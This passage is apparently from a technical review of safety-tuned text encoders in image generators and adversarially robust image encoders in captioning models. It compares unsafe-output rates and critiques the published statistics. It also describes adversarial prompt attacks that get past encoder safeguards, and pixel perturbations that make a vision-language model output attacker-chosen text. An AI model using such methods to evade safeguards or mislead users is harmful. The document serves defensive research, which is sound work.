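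With T5-Gemma, the unsafe rate was 16.6% when 0% of the training images were unsafe, 20.6% at 1.2%, 25.5% at 5% and 26.4% at 9.6%. The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to a rate of 20.6% in the full dataset and 26.2% in a dataset of one million.

Training on the smaller dataset also repeated each unsafe image about eight times as often, which could have caused the difference. To check, the researchers trained a model on a dataset with 0.6% unsafe images for twice the usual number of steps. The second half of training doubled the model's exposure to unsafe images but raised its rate only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

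Harmless prompts were almost unaffected. Between 0.5% and 1.5% of their pictures were unsafe, with no clear relation to the training data.

### CLIP against Safe-CLIP

The researchers also trained PRX with CLIP's text encoder and with Safe-CLIP's, each on the 0% and 1.2% datasets.

| Text encoder | 0% unsafe training images | 1.2% unsafe training images | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6% | 20.6% | 4.0 points |
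| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% | 3.8 points |
| Safe-CLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% | 3.4 points |

*No Safe Dose* emphasises the 42% drop from T5-Gemma to Safe-CLIP on the 0% dataset. But the two encoders differ in size, architecture and original training, and any of these could affect the rate. Poppi and colleagues made Safe-CLIP by fine-tuning CLIP, so CLIP is a fairer comparison. The drop from CLIP to Safe-CLIP is 35% on the 0% dataset and 30% on the 1.2% dataset.

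Picture quality was also nearly equal, with an FID of 29.2 for CLIP and 29.0 for Safe-CLIP on the 0% dataset, so worse pictures are unlikely to explain the lower rate. An even better control would be a CLIP fine-tuned only on Safe-CLIP's harmless training pairs, like the one Yousaf and colleagues used in their swap tests.

Unsafe training images add 3.4 to 4.0 points whichever encoder is used, so Safe-CLIP doesn't replace filtering the training data. The increase relative to the starting rate is largest with Safe-CLIP, at 35% compared with 26% for CLIP.

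### How much the rates vary between runs

Each CLIP and Safe-CLIP figure comes from a single trained model, so chance could account for part of the gap. The appendix to *No Safe Dose* gives some idea of how much. The researchers trained the T5-Gemma model five times on each of the two datasets and generated five sets of 10,000 pictures with each model. The rates ranged from 20.6% to 22.9% on the 1.2% dataset (standard deviation 0.65 points) and from 11.4% to 20.1% on the 0% dataset (standard deviation 2.7 points).

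If single CLIP and Safe-CLIP runs vary that much, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 3.8 points on the 0% dataset and 0.9 points on the 1.2% dataset. The 5.1-point gap on the 0% dataset could therefore easily be chance, but the 5.5-point gap on the 1.2% dataset is too large to be easily explained by chance.

However, the figures for the 0% dataset look wrong. One trained model has a rate of 11.4% for one set of 10,000 pictures and 19.9% for another. With sets that large, different starting noise should rarely change the rate by much more than one point. For both datasets, the first row of the published grid is also identical to the first column. The row should show one trained model with five sets of noise, and the column should show five trained models with one set of noise, so some entries are probably copying errors.

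In a later test that looks more trustworthy, two new training runs on the 0% dataset both ended at 15.6% on a sample of 4,000 prompts, after differing by one to two points at the three preceding checkpoints. If runs usually vary by about that much, Safe-CLIP's advantage over CLIP is real on both datasets, though its size is uncertain. The 1.9-point difference between T5-Gemma and CLIP could still be due to chance.

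Whether a prompt produces an unsafe picture depends heavily on the starting noise. The researchers used a model trained on the 0% dataset to generate 16 pictures for each of 256 of the test prompts. About 16% of the pictures were unsafe, but 43% of the prompts gave at least one unsafe picture. A rate based on one picture per prompt therefore understates how likely a user is to get an unsafe picture by retrying a prompt.

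### Training around an encoder and swapping one in

After a swap, the generator processes the new encoder's features as if they came from the old one, so when the new encoder redirects a request for a stabbing, the generator might produce a picture of two people talking.

A generator trained with Safe-CLIP from the start has never used CLIP's features, so it learns from scratch how to turn Safe-CLIP's features into images. If its training images include stabbings, even a slight difference between the features for a stabbing and those for a conversation could let it learn to draw the stabbing. PRX has ample capacity to learn this. According to *Training Design for Text-to-Image Models* (2026), by PRX's developer, Photoroom, the model's text and image tokens go through shared attention, so training fits those layers to whatever encoder is in place.

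In the extreme case of the rotated CLIP from the first section, a generator fitted to the original CLIP can't use the rotated one, but a generator trained with it from the start could do as well as with the original. Moving unsafe prompts to new positions therefore protects a system only if the generator still maps those positions to images as it did with the original CLIP. Once a generator is trained with the new encoder, protection depends on how much information about the unsafe content the encoder's features have lost and how hard the rest is to recover.

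Safe-CLIP seems to have made some of that information harder to use. Even with 96,000 unsafe training images, the generator had a rate of 13.0% with Safe-CLIP and 18.5% with CLIP. The researchers didn't train Safe-CLIP models on the 5% and 9.6% datasets, which would give a generator more opportunity to learn the difference between safe and unsafe prompts.

It is unclear whether training a generator with Safe-CLIP from the start works better or worse than swapping it in later. The swap cut unsafe pictures by 86% on ViSU prompts and 38% on I2P, while training from the start cut them by 30% to 35%, but the generators, prompts and classifiers all differ. *No Safe Dose* doesn't include a direct test, which would be to put Safe-CLIP into the PRX model trained with CLIP and run the same 10,000 prompts.

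Training the image generator with Safe-CLIP from the start may avoid the loss in quality caused by swapping it in later. Swapping Safe-CLIP into Stable Diffusion raised the FID by 1.0, while PRX, which was trained with its encoder from the start, did about equally well with either encoder.

The two approaches also suit different developers. *No Safe Dose* treats the encoder as a choice to make before training, since replacing it later is difficult. Poppi and colleagues designed ShieldCLIP for reuse in existing systems without changes to the generator, but it only works with systems built on the same CLIP, so it would not fit a generator trained with T5-Gemma.

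### Where the remaining unsafe output comes from

Even when trained without any flagged images, the T5-Gemma model produced unsafe pictures 16.6% of the time. The first version of *No Safe Dose*, from May 2026, described this remaining rate as "rooted in the text encoder's own pretraining". Its main evidence was that using Safe-CLIP as the encoder lowered the rate. It also noted that a T5-Gemma generator three times as large had almost the same rate (16.3%).

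The conclusion doesn't follow from this evidence. The encoder passes a request for a stabbing to the generator, which has to draw it. Weakening that request lowers the rate of unsafe images no matter where the generator's ability to draw stabbings came from. A revised version drops the claim and points to the generator instead.

One of its new tests tried to remove unsafe content from T5-Gemma's features. The researchers averaged the features of 400 unsafe prompts and of 400 safe ones, and called the difference an "unsafe direction". The rate was 16.8% when they removed that direction during generation and 15.6% when they didn't, each with a margin of about 1.1 points. This is only weak evidence against the encoder's role, because a generator can still find a concept in features where linear tests can't detect it, as the theorems on erasure showed.

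#### Unsafe images that the labeller missed

LlavaGuard may have left unsafe images in the 0% dataset. The researchers therefore kept only images that all four classifiers labeled safe, which removed another 14.7%, and trained again. The rate fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. In a comparison of two smaller datasets of equal size, the stricter filter lowered the rate by 1.5 points. So missed images seem to account for a few points at most, unless all four classifiers miss the same kinds of image.

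The researchers also argue that missed images are too rare to matter much, since a majority of the other three classifiers flagged only 1.0% of the 0% dataset. This isn't convincing by itself, because their own results show that 1.2% of unsafe images can add four points. Retraining on the stricter dataset is the better test.

The remainder also appears when the training images are real rather than synthetic. A model trained on 1.49 million real web images that LlavaGuard classified as safe had a rate of 23.1%.

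#### Classifier error

The four classifiers disagree considerably about the level of unsafe output. These are their rates for the models trained on the 0% dataset.

| Classifier | CLIP | Safe-CLIP | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 14.7% | 9.6% | 35% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 7.7% | 3.9% | 49% |
| ShieldGemma | 17.2% | 11.1% | 35% |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 9.2% | 5.9% | 36% |

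Safe-CLIP does better under all of the classifiers, but the amount of unsafe output that remains with it could be 4% or 11%, depending on the classifier.

Some of LlavaGuard's flags are probably false alarms caused by malformed pictures. It flagged 33.5% of the pictures from a model trained on the 0% dataset for 25,000 steps, but only 15.6% when the model had trained for 100,000 steps. The less-trained model is unlikely to have been twice as good at drawing unsafe scenes. The researchers also found that fine-tuning for too long produced visual artifacts that triggered the classifier. The low rate on harmless prompts doesn't rule out such false alarms, because a malformed picture of a wound is more likely to be flagged than a malformed picture of a dog.

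#### Other pretrained models

PRX's training also uses pretrained vision models, which learned from images that the researchers did not filter. One technique runs each training image through a frozen vision model and adds a loss that pushes the generator's internal features towards that model's. Photoroom's *PRX Part 3* (2026), a similar training recipe, uses DINOv3 for this. Two further losses use other pretrained networks to compare the generator's output with the training image.

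With the 0% dataset, these models never give the generator features from a flagged image. They could still have an indirect effect by helping it learn what objects look like and how to arrange them. No run in *No Safe Dose* omits these models, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

#### Harmless parts combined into harmful scenes

A generator that has seen knives, people and red paint in separate harmless images might be able to combine them into a stabbing. Research on harmless pictures makes this plausible. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) found that some diffusion models can draw more objects in one image than they saw together in training, while others fail.

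*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) trained generators on faces with four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smile, and tested them on the other four. Models with continuous training objectives, the kind PRX uses, did better than models with discrete ones. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) adds that the number of different combinations in the training data matters more than the number of images. If that also holds for unsafe scenes, a large and varied dataset would teach a generator to compose them even if developers filter it well.

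The rates by category in *No Safe Dose* fit this explanation. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the flagged training images, yet the share of output pictures in that category rose only from 2.9% with none of those images to 3.7% with the 9.6% dataset. The generator evidently needed few flagged examples to draw such scenes. For nudity, which is harder to assemble from harmless parts, the share rose from 2.7% to 5.1%. A decisive test, which *No Safe Dose* does not include, would keep certain harmless objects from appearing together in training and then prompt the generator for a harmful scene that combines them.

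Fine-tuning provides further evidence that the generator affects the unsafe rate. The researchers fine-tuned two models trained on the 0% dataset, using about 3,100 attractive pictures that none of the four classifiers had flagged. On the sample of 4,000 prompts, the unsafe rate rose from 15.8% to 24.5% with T5-Gemma and from 9.2% to 18.6% with Safe-CLIP. The researchers suggest that the rate rose because fine-tuning made the generator more capable and its pictures more realistic. The rate with Safe-CLIP was still about 6 points lower than with T5-Gemma, but it had doubled without any change to the encoder, so a test of the encoder alone could not have detected the increase.

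## Safety-tuned text encoders in other diffusion models and under adversarial prompts

The swap tests of Safe-CLIP used a few versions of Stable Diffusion and prompts not written to get past a safety-tuned encoder. Users can instead try adversarial prompts, which are chosen to make a generator produce unsafe content despite its safeguards. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of these prompts that lead to a picture a classifier flags. Ahn and Jung (2025), in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, ran four published collections of adversarial prompts on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and checked the pictures with NudeNet. The success rate averaged 78.0% with the original encoder and still 37.3% with Safe-CLIP.

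Three other methods, AdvUnlearn, SafeText and DES, do much better in tests of this kind. They differ in how they change the encoder and in whether training uses the generator.

### What each method changes in the encoder

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced AdvUnlearn in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. Its training uses the generator. The denoiser's weights stay fixed, but the loss depends on the denoiser's noise estimates, not on the features. For a prompt about nudity, the target is

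$$\varepsilon_0-\eta\,(\varepsilon_c-\varepsilon_0)$$

where ε₀ and ε_c are the original system's estimates without and with the prompt, and η is 1. The original prompt moves the estimate from ε₀ to ε_c. The target is equally far from ε₀ in the opposite direction, so the prompt now steers the picture away from nudity. At each of 1,000 steps, the program looks for an altered prompt that still brings nudity back and trains the encoder on that prompt. Another loss keeps the noise estimates for harmless prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by an object's name, close to the original ones.

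When Zhang and colleagues tuned the encoder towards the same target without that last part, and without adversarial prompts, the attack success rate on Stable Diffusion v1.4 fell from 100% to 3.5%, but the FID rose from 16.7 to 59.1. An encoder can therefore look very safe because it has ruined the images. AdvUnlearn had an attack success rate of 21.1% and an FID of 19.3.

Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, use no information about the generator. If T₀ is the original encoder and T the new one, training minimises

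$$\|T(p)-T_0(p)\|_2+0.2\,\bigl|\cos(T(u),T_0(u))\bigr|$$

averaged over harmless prompts p and unsafe prompts u. The first term keeps harmless prompts in place. The second is smallest when an unsafe prompt's new features are at a right angle to its old ones. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a great many directions satisfy that condition, and the loss doesn't prefer any of them. SafeText therefore relies on the generator to make something harmless out of whatever features result.

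*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that most methods of this type protect harmless prompts by keeping the cosine similarity to their old features high. SafeText uses distance, which depends on the features' length as well as their direction, and Hu and colleagues found that this kept harmless pictures much closer to the originals. They also changed features directly, without training an encoder, and found that rotating the features of unsafe prompts by a distance of 20 removed 99.3% of the nudity, while lengthening them by 20 removed 35.7%. Both changes considerably altered the pictures for harmless prompts.

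DES (Distorting Embedding Space), Ahn and Jung's own method, also trains on features alone. For each unsafe prompt, it finds the harmless prompt with the *least* similar features, s, and sets the target

$$t=s-\alpha\,\frac{n}{\|n\|}$$

where n stands for the features of "nudity" and α is 200. The subtraction is necessary because even these harmless prompts had some similarity to "nudity". Another loss gives the word "nudity" the features of an empty prompt, and a further one keeps harmless prompts near their old positions. Safe-CLIP tries to preserve the harmless part of a request, whereas DES may turn it into something unrelated, such as a painting of a fox.

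### One encoder in four generators

Zhang and colleagues moved the encoder they had trained with Stable Diffusion v1.4 into three other generators without further training. They then attacked each system with a method that uses full access to the model to search for new prompts.

| Generator | Attack success, own encoder | Attack success, AdvUnlearn | FID, own encoder | FID, AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
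| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 100% | 21.1% | 16.7 | 19.3 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 95.7% | 16.2% | 16.9 | 19.3 |
| Protogen | 83.1% | 43.0% | 20.6 | 24.5 |
| DreamShaper | 90.1% | 61.3% | 23.0 | 27.4 |

All four systems use the same AdvUnlearn encoder, but the attack success rate ranges from 16% to 61%, so the encoder alone does not determine how well a system resists attack. Protogen and DreamShaper are versions of Stable Diffusion trained further for particular styles. With their own encoders, they had the lowest attack success rates of the four, so they were not easier targets to begin with.

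The likely reason is that AdvUnlearn learned features that steer the v1.4 denoiser away from nudity, and a denoiser with different weights can respond differently to the same features. Some of the difference may also come from the attack, because it found different prompts for each system. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the encoder remains effective in dissimilar generators. It does lower the attack success rate, but three in five attacks on DreamShaper still succeeded. Image quality also fell more in the two customised models, where the FID rose by about 4 points, compared with 2.5 in the others.

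Hu and colleagues tested SafeText on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and five other generators, including SDXL. Their results show that the method works on several generators, but they don't report moving a single tuned encoder from one generator to another.

They also use a different measure, the average share of nude body parts that disappears after tuning. NudeNet counts the body parts in pictures made from the same starting noise before and after tuning. If tuning reduces the count from four to one in every picture, the score is 75%, although every picture still shows nudity. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, SafeText scored at least 98.7% on ordinary unsafe prompts and at least 98.4% on adversarial ones. Its lowest scores on the other generators were 90.2% and 91.1%, both with SDXL. SDXL's two text encoders don't fully explain its lower scores, because SafeText scored at least 93.6% on Juggernaut X, which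 is built on SDXL and also has two.

### When the attacker has full access

Adversarial prompts that worked on one system may fail on another, so testing a new encoder with published prompts can make it look safer than it is. Ahn and Jung therefore also ran four attacks that adapt to the system under test. The table shows attack success rates on Stable Diffusion v1.5.

| Encoder | Published prompts, average | Adapted attacks, average | Most successful adapted attack |
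|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0% | 75.7% | 98.1% |
| Safe-CLIP | 37.3% | 41.2% | 77.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.4% | 7.2% | 19.7% |
| DES | 0.52% | 6.5% | 18.3% |

The 0.52% that Ahn and Jung emphasise applies only to four collections of prompts. An attacker with full access succeeded 18.3% of the time against the same encoder in the same generator. DES's lead over AdvUnlearn in the last column is also tiny. If the test used 142 prompts, which would fit the percentages, the lead is two prompts.

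Even the same attack can give very different results. The CCE attack, which is not limited to text a user could type, succeeded 39.4% of the time against AdvUnlearn in Zhang and colleagues' test and 6.2% of the time in Ahn and Jung's. In Ahn and Jung's test, CCE succeeded only 35.1% of the time against the original encoder, so their version was probably weaker.

### Why DES did worse on FLUX.1

FLUX.1 is a newer image generator with two text encoders, CLIP and T5-XXL, a much larger encoder taken from a language model. Ahn and Jung report an average attack success rate of 9.47% for DES on FLUX.1 in their abstract, but the four rates in their results average 8.86%. Both figures are at least 17 times the 0.52% on Stable Diffusion v1.5.

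| Prompt collection | Stable Diffusion v1.5, original | Stable Diffusion v1.5, DES | FLUX.1, original | FLUX.1, DES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 45.2% | 0.0% | 37.1% | 8.1% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 73.9% | 0.4% | 36.4% | 6.6% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 98.1% | 0.9% | 88.8% | 11.2% |
| P4D | 94.9% | 0.7% | 63.2% | 9.6% |

This gap is too large to be due to chance. The percentages imply about 1,500 prompts in total, of which roughly 7 succeeded on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 114 on FLUX.1.

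The choice of test doesn't explain it either, because these prompts were less effective on FLUX.1 to begin with. *InGuard* (2026) notes that the Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion prompts target earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, so results on newer generators depend on how well the attacks transfer. In its tests of five newer generators without safeguards, the MMA-Diffusion prompts produced pornographic images only 1.2% to 25.5% of the time. If anything, the 9% rate understates how often prompts made for FLUX.1 could succeed. Ahn and Jung's tests with adapted attacks would be more informative, but they used Stable Diffusion.

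That leaves the generator and its text encoders. Ahn and Jung tuned both encoders, but separately and with the same settings. CLIP and T5 features may differ in scale, so subtracting a vector of length 200 may be a large change for one encoder and a small one for the other. DES also picks the least similar harmless prompt separately in each encoder's feature space. The two encoders can therefore map one unsafe prompt to two unrelated harmless ones, a combination FLUX.1 is unlikely to have been trained on.

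Alternatively, FLUX.1's denoiser may generate nudity more readily from nearly harmless features. The comparison changes both the generator and the encoders, so it can't separate these explanations. Tuning one FLUX.1 encoder at a time and running the same prompts would help, as would trying several values of α for T5.

### When only one of two text encoders is safe

In a generator with two text encoders, both receive the user's prompt, so if a developer replaces only one, the other still encodes any unsafe content in it.

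SDXL shows how that content gets through. A matrix turns the joined token features of its two encoders, f₁ and f₂, into keys. Multiplying a joined vector by a matrix is the same as multiplying each part by its own block of the matrix and adding the results:

$$k=W_1f_1(x)+W_2f_2(x)$$

A token's score in cross-attention is therefore the sum of one contribution from each encoder. Suppose a violent word has a score of 3, with 1 from f₁ and 2 from f₂, and the only other token has a score of 0. The violent word then gets about 95% of the attention weight. Replacing f₁ with a safe encoder that contributes 0 for that word lowers its score to 2, but the word still gets about 88% of the weight. The new encoder is as safe as claimed, but it hardly changes what the generator receives.

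When a generator uses several text encoders, the benefit of making one safe depends on what the generator takes from each. FLUX.1 gets its token features from T5 and only a pooled embedding from CLIP. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) changed only the T5 features in FLUX.1, and the number of unsafe images still fell substantially. An unprotected second encoder is therefore not always a serious problem, but only a test of the complete generator can show whether it is.

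When Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested misspelled prompts on SDXL, they replaced both of its text encoders with robust versions. Generators can still produce content that their text encoders suppress, so input that bypasses the encoders, such as an image prompt, can elicit it.

### Generators with a language model as text encoder

Many newer generators don't use CLIP. Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, as its text encoder, and Z-Image-Turbo uses the language model Qwen3. An encoder tuned from CLIP doesn't fit their interfaces, so only the tuning method can transfer to these generators.

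*Keep It CALM* (2026) gives some reason to expect that it can. It measures how removing an "unsafe" component changes the features of different prompts in three encoders: Stable Diffusion's CLIP, the larger OpenCLIP encoder in SDXL, and T5. In all three, the features of unsafe prompts changed most, but the amount of change differed between encoders, so a setting that works for one may be too weak or too strong for another.

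*Do Models Share Safety Representations?* goes further and tests complete generators. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts and averaged the difference between their features in an ordinary language model such as Llama 3.1. This gave a "safety direction". They used harmless prompts to learn a mapping from that model's features to those of the image generator's text encoder, then added the mapped direction to every token feature:

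$$\hat h=h+\alpha v$$

Here h is a token feature, v is the mapped direction and α sets the strength. The researchers found that mapped directions reduced unsafe output in FLUX.1, Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo about as much as directions learned on the target generator with unsafe prompts. Their method changes the features after encoding and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, so it does not replace the encoder. But it acts at the same interface between encoder and generator, and its success suggests that much of these generators' unsafe output also depends on their text encoder's features.

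*InGuard* combines three safeguards in five recent generators, including Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo. A classifier reads the text encoder's features and blocks the worst prompts, a second component alters the features of risky ones, and a detector checks the partly generated picture. Without protection, sexual prompts from *InGuard*'s own benchmark led to pornographic pictures 30.5% to 76.9% of the time, depending on the generator. With all three safeguards, 97.9% to 98.8% of results were safe on the full benchmark, which also covers gore and protected characters. These safety rates are for the combination, which includes the detector because altered features sometimes still lead to an unsafe picture.

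The older test collections are also less useful for such generators because they leave little room to measure an improvement. Without safeguards, the same five generators produced pornographic pictures from I2P's sexual prompts only 3.2% to 16.5% of the time.

### Offensive words drawn in the picture

A safety-tuned encoder covers the harms its developers targeted. DES was designed to prevent nudity. Ahn and Jung had to retrain it with 8,931 additional prompt pairs to cover violence, hate and four other categories. The share of images from I2P prompts that Q16 flagged in these categories fell from 30.1% to 1.9%, but the FID was worse, at 19.1 compared with 15.4 for the nudity-only version.

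Newer image generators can draw legible text, which creates a harm that Safe-CLIP's developers did not include. A user can request an otherwise harmless scene, such as a panda holding a sign, with a slur written on the sign. Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* with 437 offensive words and 218 prompt templates. They used a program to read the text in each image, then measured how well its characters matched the requested word with an F1 score, where 100 is a perfect match.

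Kumar and colleagues adapted Safe-CLIP's training to Stable Diffusion 3, which has two CLIP text encoders and a T5 encoder. They tried ten weightings of the text losses. The best one lowered the score for offensive words from 93 to 60.1, but it also lowered the score for harmless words from 90 to 65.8. With the other nine, the two drops differed by at most 5 points. Some offensive words remained readable, and some harmless ones came out misspelled.

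This is probably because Safe-CLIP's training pairs differ in meaning, while drawing a word correctly depends on its spelling. Changing the features enough to garble a slur may also garble harmless text such as "Stay happy".

Kumar and colleagues then trained both CLIP encoders on custom pairs, each matching an offensive word with a harmless one of similar spelling or meaning. Whether this helped depends on the measure. The F1 score fell more for harmless words (from 90 to 60) than for offensive ones (from 92.6 to 69.1). But the number of edits needed to turn the closest text in the image into the requested word changed more for offensive words (by 2.05) than for harmless ones (by 0.75). The researchers base their claim of success on the edit count.

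They also left T5 out of the generator to avoid another source of offensive text. The protected system is therefore Stable Diffusion 3 without one of its three text encoders. The usual configuration includes T5, which still represents the offensive word as before.

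## Adversarially robust image encoders in captioning models

The encoders described so far mostly handle unsafe requests from users, but in a vision-language model the user can be the victim. An attacker can change a picture's pixels so slightly that it looks the same, then post it online. A model that captions the picture may then produce text the attacker chose, such as an instruction to visit a fraudulent website. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained an image encoder called FARE to resist such changes and swapped it into LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo.

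### How FARE and TeCoA train an encoder

FARE stands for "fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings". Let f₀ be CLIP's original image encoder and f the new one, which starts as a copy. The loss for a training picture x is

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\|f(x')-f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

A search procedure looks for the altered picture x′ whose features under the new encoder f are furthest from the features the original encoder gives the unaltered picture. Training then changes f to shorten that distance. Each pixel value in x′ can differ from the unaltered picture by at most ε.

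The loss also covers clean pictures, because the unaltered picture counts as one of the permitted versions. Suppose training reduced the loss for a picture to 4, which is a distance of 2. The new features of the clean picture would then be at most 2 away from the old ones, so LLaVA's projection layer and language model would still receive nearly the features they were fitted to, and the encoder could be swapped in without retraining. The encoder would also be adversarially robust, because the features of any two permitted versions would be at most 4 apart.

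FARE is designed to keep the old encoder's guarantees for ordinary pictures and extend them to slightly altered ones, which in contract terms is a refinement. Redirection has to break the old guarantee for unsafe inputs, so FARE is better suited to replacing an encoder.

Schlarmann and colleagues trained their encoder with two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP and required no labels.

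TeCoA, an earlier method, does use ImageNet's labels. It turns each class name into a text such as "a photo of a dog" and trains the image encoder so that an attacked picture still matches the text for its own class best:

$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(f(x'),\,T(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(f(x'),\,T(t_k))}}$$

Here T is CLIP's text encoder, t_k is the text for class k, and y is the correct class. The loss doesn't compare the new features with the old ones, so training can distort any information that doesn't help distinguish ImageNet's classes. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes the result as overfitting, which FARE reduces. Cosine similarity ignores the length of the features, so training can change that too, and LLaVA receives the features without scaling them to length 1.

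Schlarmann and colleagues measured the distance between each encoder's features and CLIP's original features of the clean picture. They reported average squared distances, and the table gives the square roots of those averages.

| Pictures | CLIP | TeCoA | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 17.1 | 6.9 |
| Attacked | 30.1 | 18.3 | 9.0 |

TeCoA's features are already far from CLIP's before any attack, though an attack adds little to that distance. Schlarmann and colleagues attribute TeCoA's poorer results in zero-shot classification and other downstream tasks to this initial distortion.

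### Attack sizes and caption scores

Computers usually store the red, green and blue values of a pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so researchers state the size of an attack in fractions of 255. At 4/255, an attacker can raise or lower each value by up to 4, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. The attacker can do this to all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel picture. Schlarmann and colleagues consider changes of 2/255 completely imperceptible and think that an attentive user could notice changes of 4/255.

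These studies score captions with CIDEr, which compares a model's caption with several that people wrote for the same picture. It counts the words and short phrases they share and gives more weight to those that are rare in the whole collection of captions, so sharing "surfboard" counts for more than sharing "a". Good systems can score above 100 because the score isn't a percentage. CIDEr measures agreement with human descriptions, so a high score doesn't mean a caption is safe.

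### The 2024 results

Schlarmann and colleagues first tried to make LLaVA output one of six chosen texts, using 25 pictures for each. With the original CLIP, the attack succeeded on all 150 pictures at perturbation limits of both 2/255 and 4/255. With FARE trained at 4/255, it never succeeded. They concluded that such attacks on users were "no longer possible" once FARE replaced CLIP.

They also ran untargeted attacks, which only try to make the output wrong. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, with everything except the image encoder kept fixed. The sizes in the column headings are the ε values used in training. VQAv2 and TextVQA are collections of questions about pictures, and the TextVQA questions require reading text in the pictures.

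| Test | CLIP | FARE, 2/255 | FARE, 4/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, clean (CIDEr) | 115.5 | 109.9 | 102.4 | 88.3 |
| COCO captions, attacked at 4/255 (CIDEr) | 3.1 | 31.0 | 40.9 | 35.3 |
| VQAv2, clean | 74.5% | 71.7% | 68.3% | 63.2% |
| VQAv2, attacked at 4/255 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 30.5% | 31.7% |
| TextVQA, clean | 37.1% | 31.9% | 27.6% | 20.7% |
| POPE, clean (F1 score) | 84.5 | 80.8 | 76.3 | 72.2 |

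LLaVA still writes usable captions with a replacement encoder it was never trained with. With the more robust FARE encoder, it keeps 89% of the original COCO score on clean pictures, but it does worse on detail and loses about a quarter of its accuracy on questions that involve reading. Training the encoder at 2/255 lowers scores on clean pictures less but gives less protection. Even the better-protected system loses 60% of its clean caption score under attack, though it still does much better than the system with the original encoder, which scores nearly zero.

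In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) found another drawback of FARE by degrading COCO pictures in ordinary ways, such as adding fog, at five levels of severity. Between the mildest and the thickest fog, LLaVA's caption score fell by 14% with CLIP and by 84% with FARE. With JPEG compression, FARE's score fell slightly less than CLIP's. FARE's training covers small changes to each pixel value, but thick fog changes many values by a lot.

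The rest of this section uses "FARE" for the version trained at 4/255, unless it gives another value.

### How much depends on the attack

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested LLaVA with a wider range of encoders. The table gives CIDEr scores averaged over COCO and Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs.

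| Image encoder in LLaVA | Clean | Single attack, 4/255 | Single attack, 8/255 | Ensemble attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 49.4 | 30.3 | 11.2 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 |

The single attack runs for 100 steps to make one of a picture's human captions less probable. The ensemble attack, which the paper marks with an asterisk, repeats this with several human captions. It then sets aside the pictures whose score has dropped below a threshold and attacks the rest again with more precise arithmetic.

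Both attacks on the right of the table can change each pixel value by up to the same amount. FARE keeps 45% of its clean score under the single attack and 15% under the ensemble attack. One likely reason is that resembling any of the human captions raises a caption's CIDEr score, so the single attack, which targets only one of them, can leave a caption that still matches another.

Schlarmann and colleagues had already found a similar gap between attacks. On OpenFlamingo with FARE at 4/255, an older single attack reduced the COCO score to 55.6, while their ensemble of attacks reduced it to 21.7. The ensemble also ran faster, in 40 minutes instead of five hours. A weak attack can even make an unprotected encoder look partly robust. In the 2026 tests, LLaVA with ordinary CLIP answered 26% of VQAv2 questions correctly under the single attack at 8/255, and none under the ensemble.

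Targeted attacks also succeeded at 8/255, contrary to the claim that they were no longer possible. In their 2025 paper, Malik and colleagues got LLaVA with FARE to produce the attacker's text in 12% of trials, while in their 2026 paper they report that such attacks mostly succeeded. The later study retrained FARE for 336 by 336 pixel images, which may explain part of the difference because an attacker can change more than twice as many values as in the original 224 by 224 version.

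Results for Sim-CLIP, a similar replacement encoder, also differ between studies. *Sim-CLIP* (2024) reports COCO scores up to 7.6 points higher than earlier robust CLIP encoders at 8/255. When the 2026 study retrained Sim-CLIP and FARE, Sim-CLIP scored 10.5 points lower than FARE on COCO under the single attack and 3 points lower under the ensemble.

### Attacking the encoder or the whole system

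The distances reported for TeCoA and FARE come from attacks on the encoder alone, which search for the image that changes its features most. The caption scores come from attacks on the whole system, which use the encoder, projection layer and language model to search for the image that makes the correct caption least probable.

Attacks on the encoder and attacks on the whole system both affect the caption only through the features, but they can push the features in different directions. Suppose the features have two entries and the language model uses only the second. An attacker can move the first entry by up to 5 or the second by up to 1. An attack on the encoder would move the first entry and leave the caption unchanged. An attack on the system would move the second and could ruin the caption. If a new encoder reduced the 5 to 2 but left the 1 alone, its measured sensitivity would fall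 by 60%, but the captions would be just as vulnerable.

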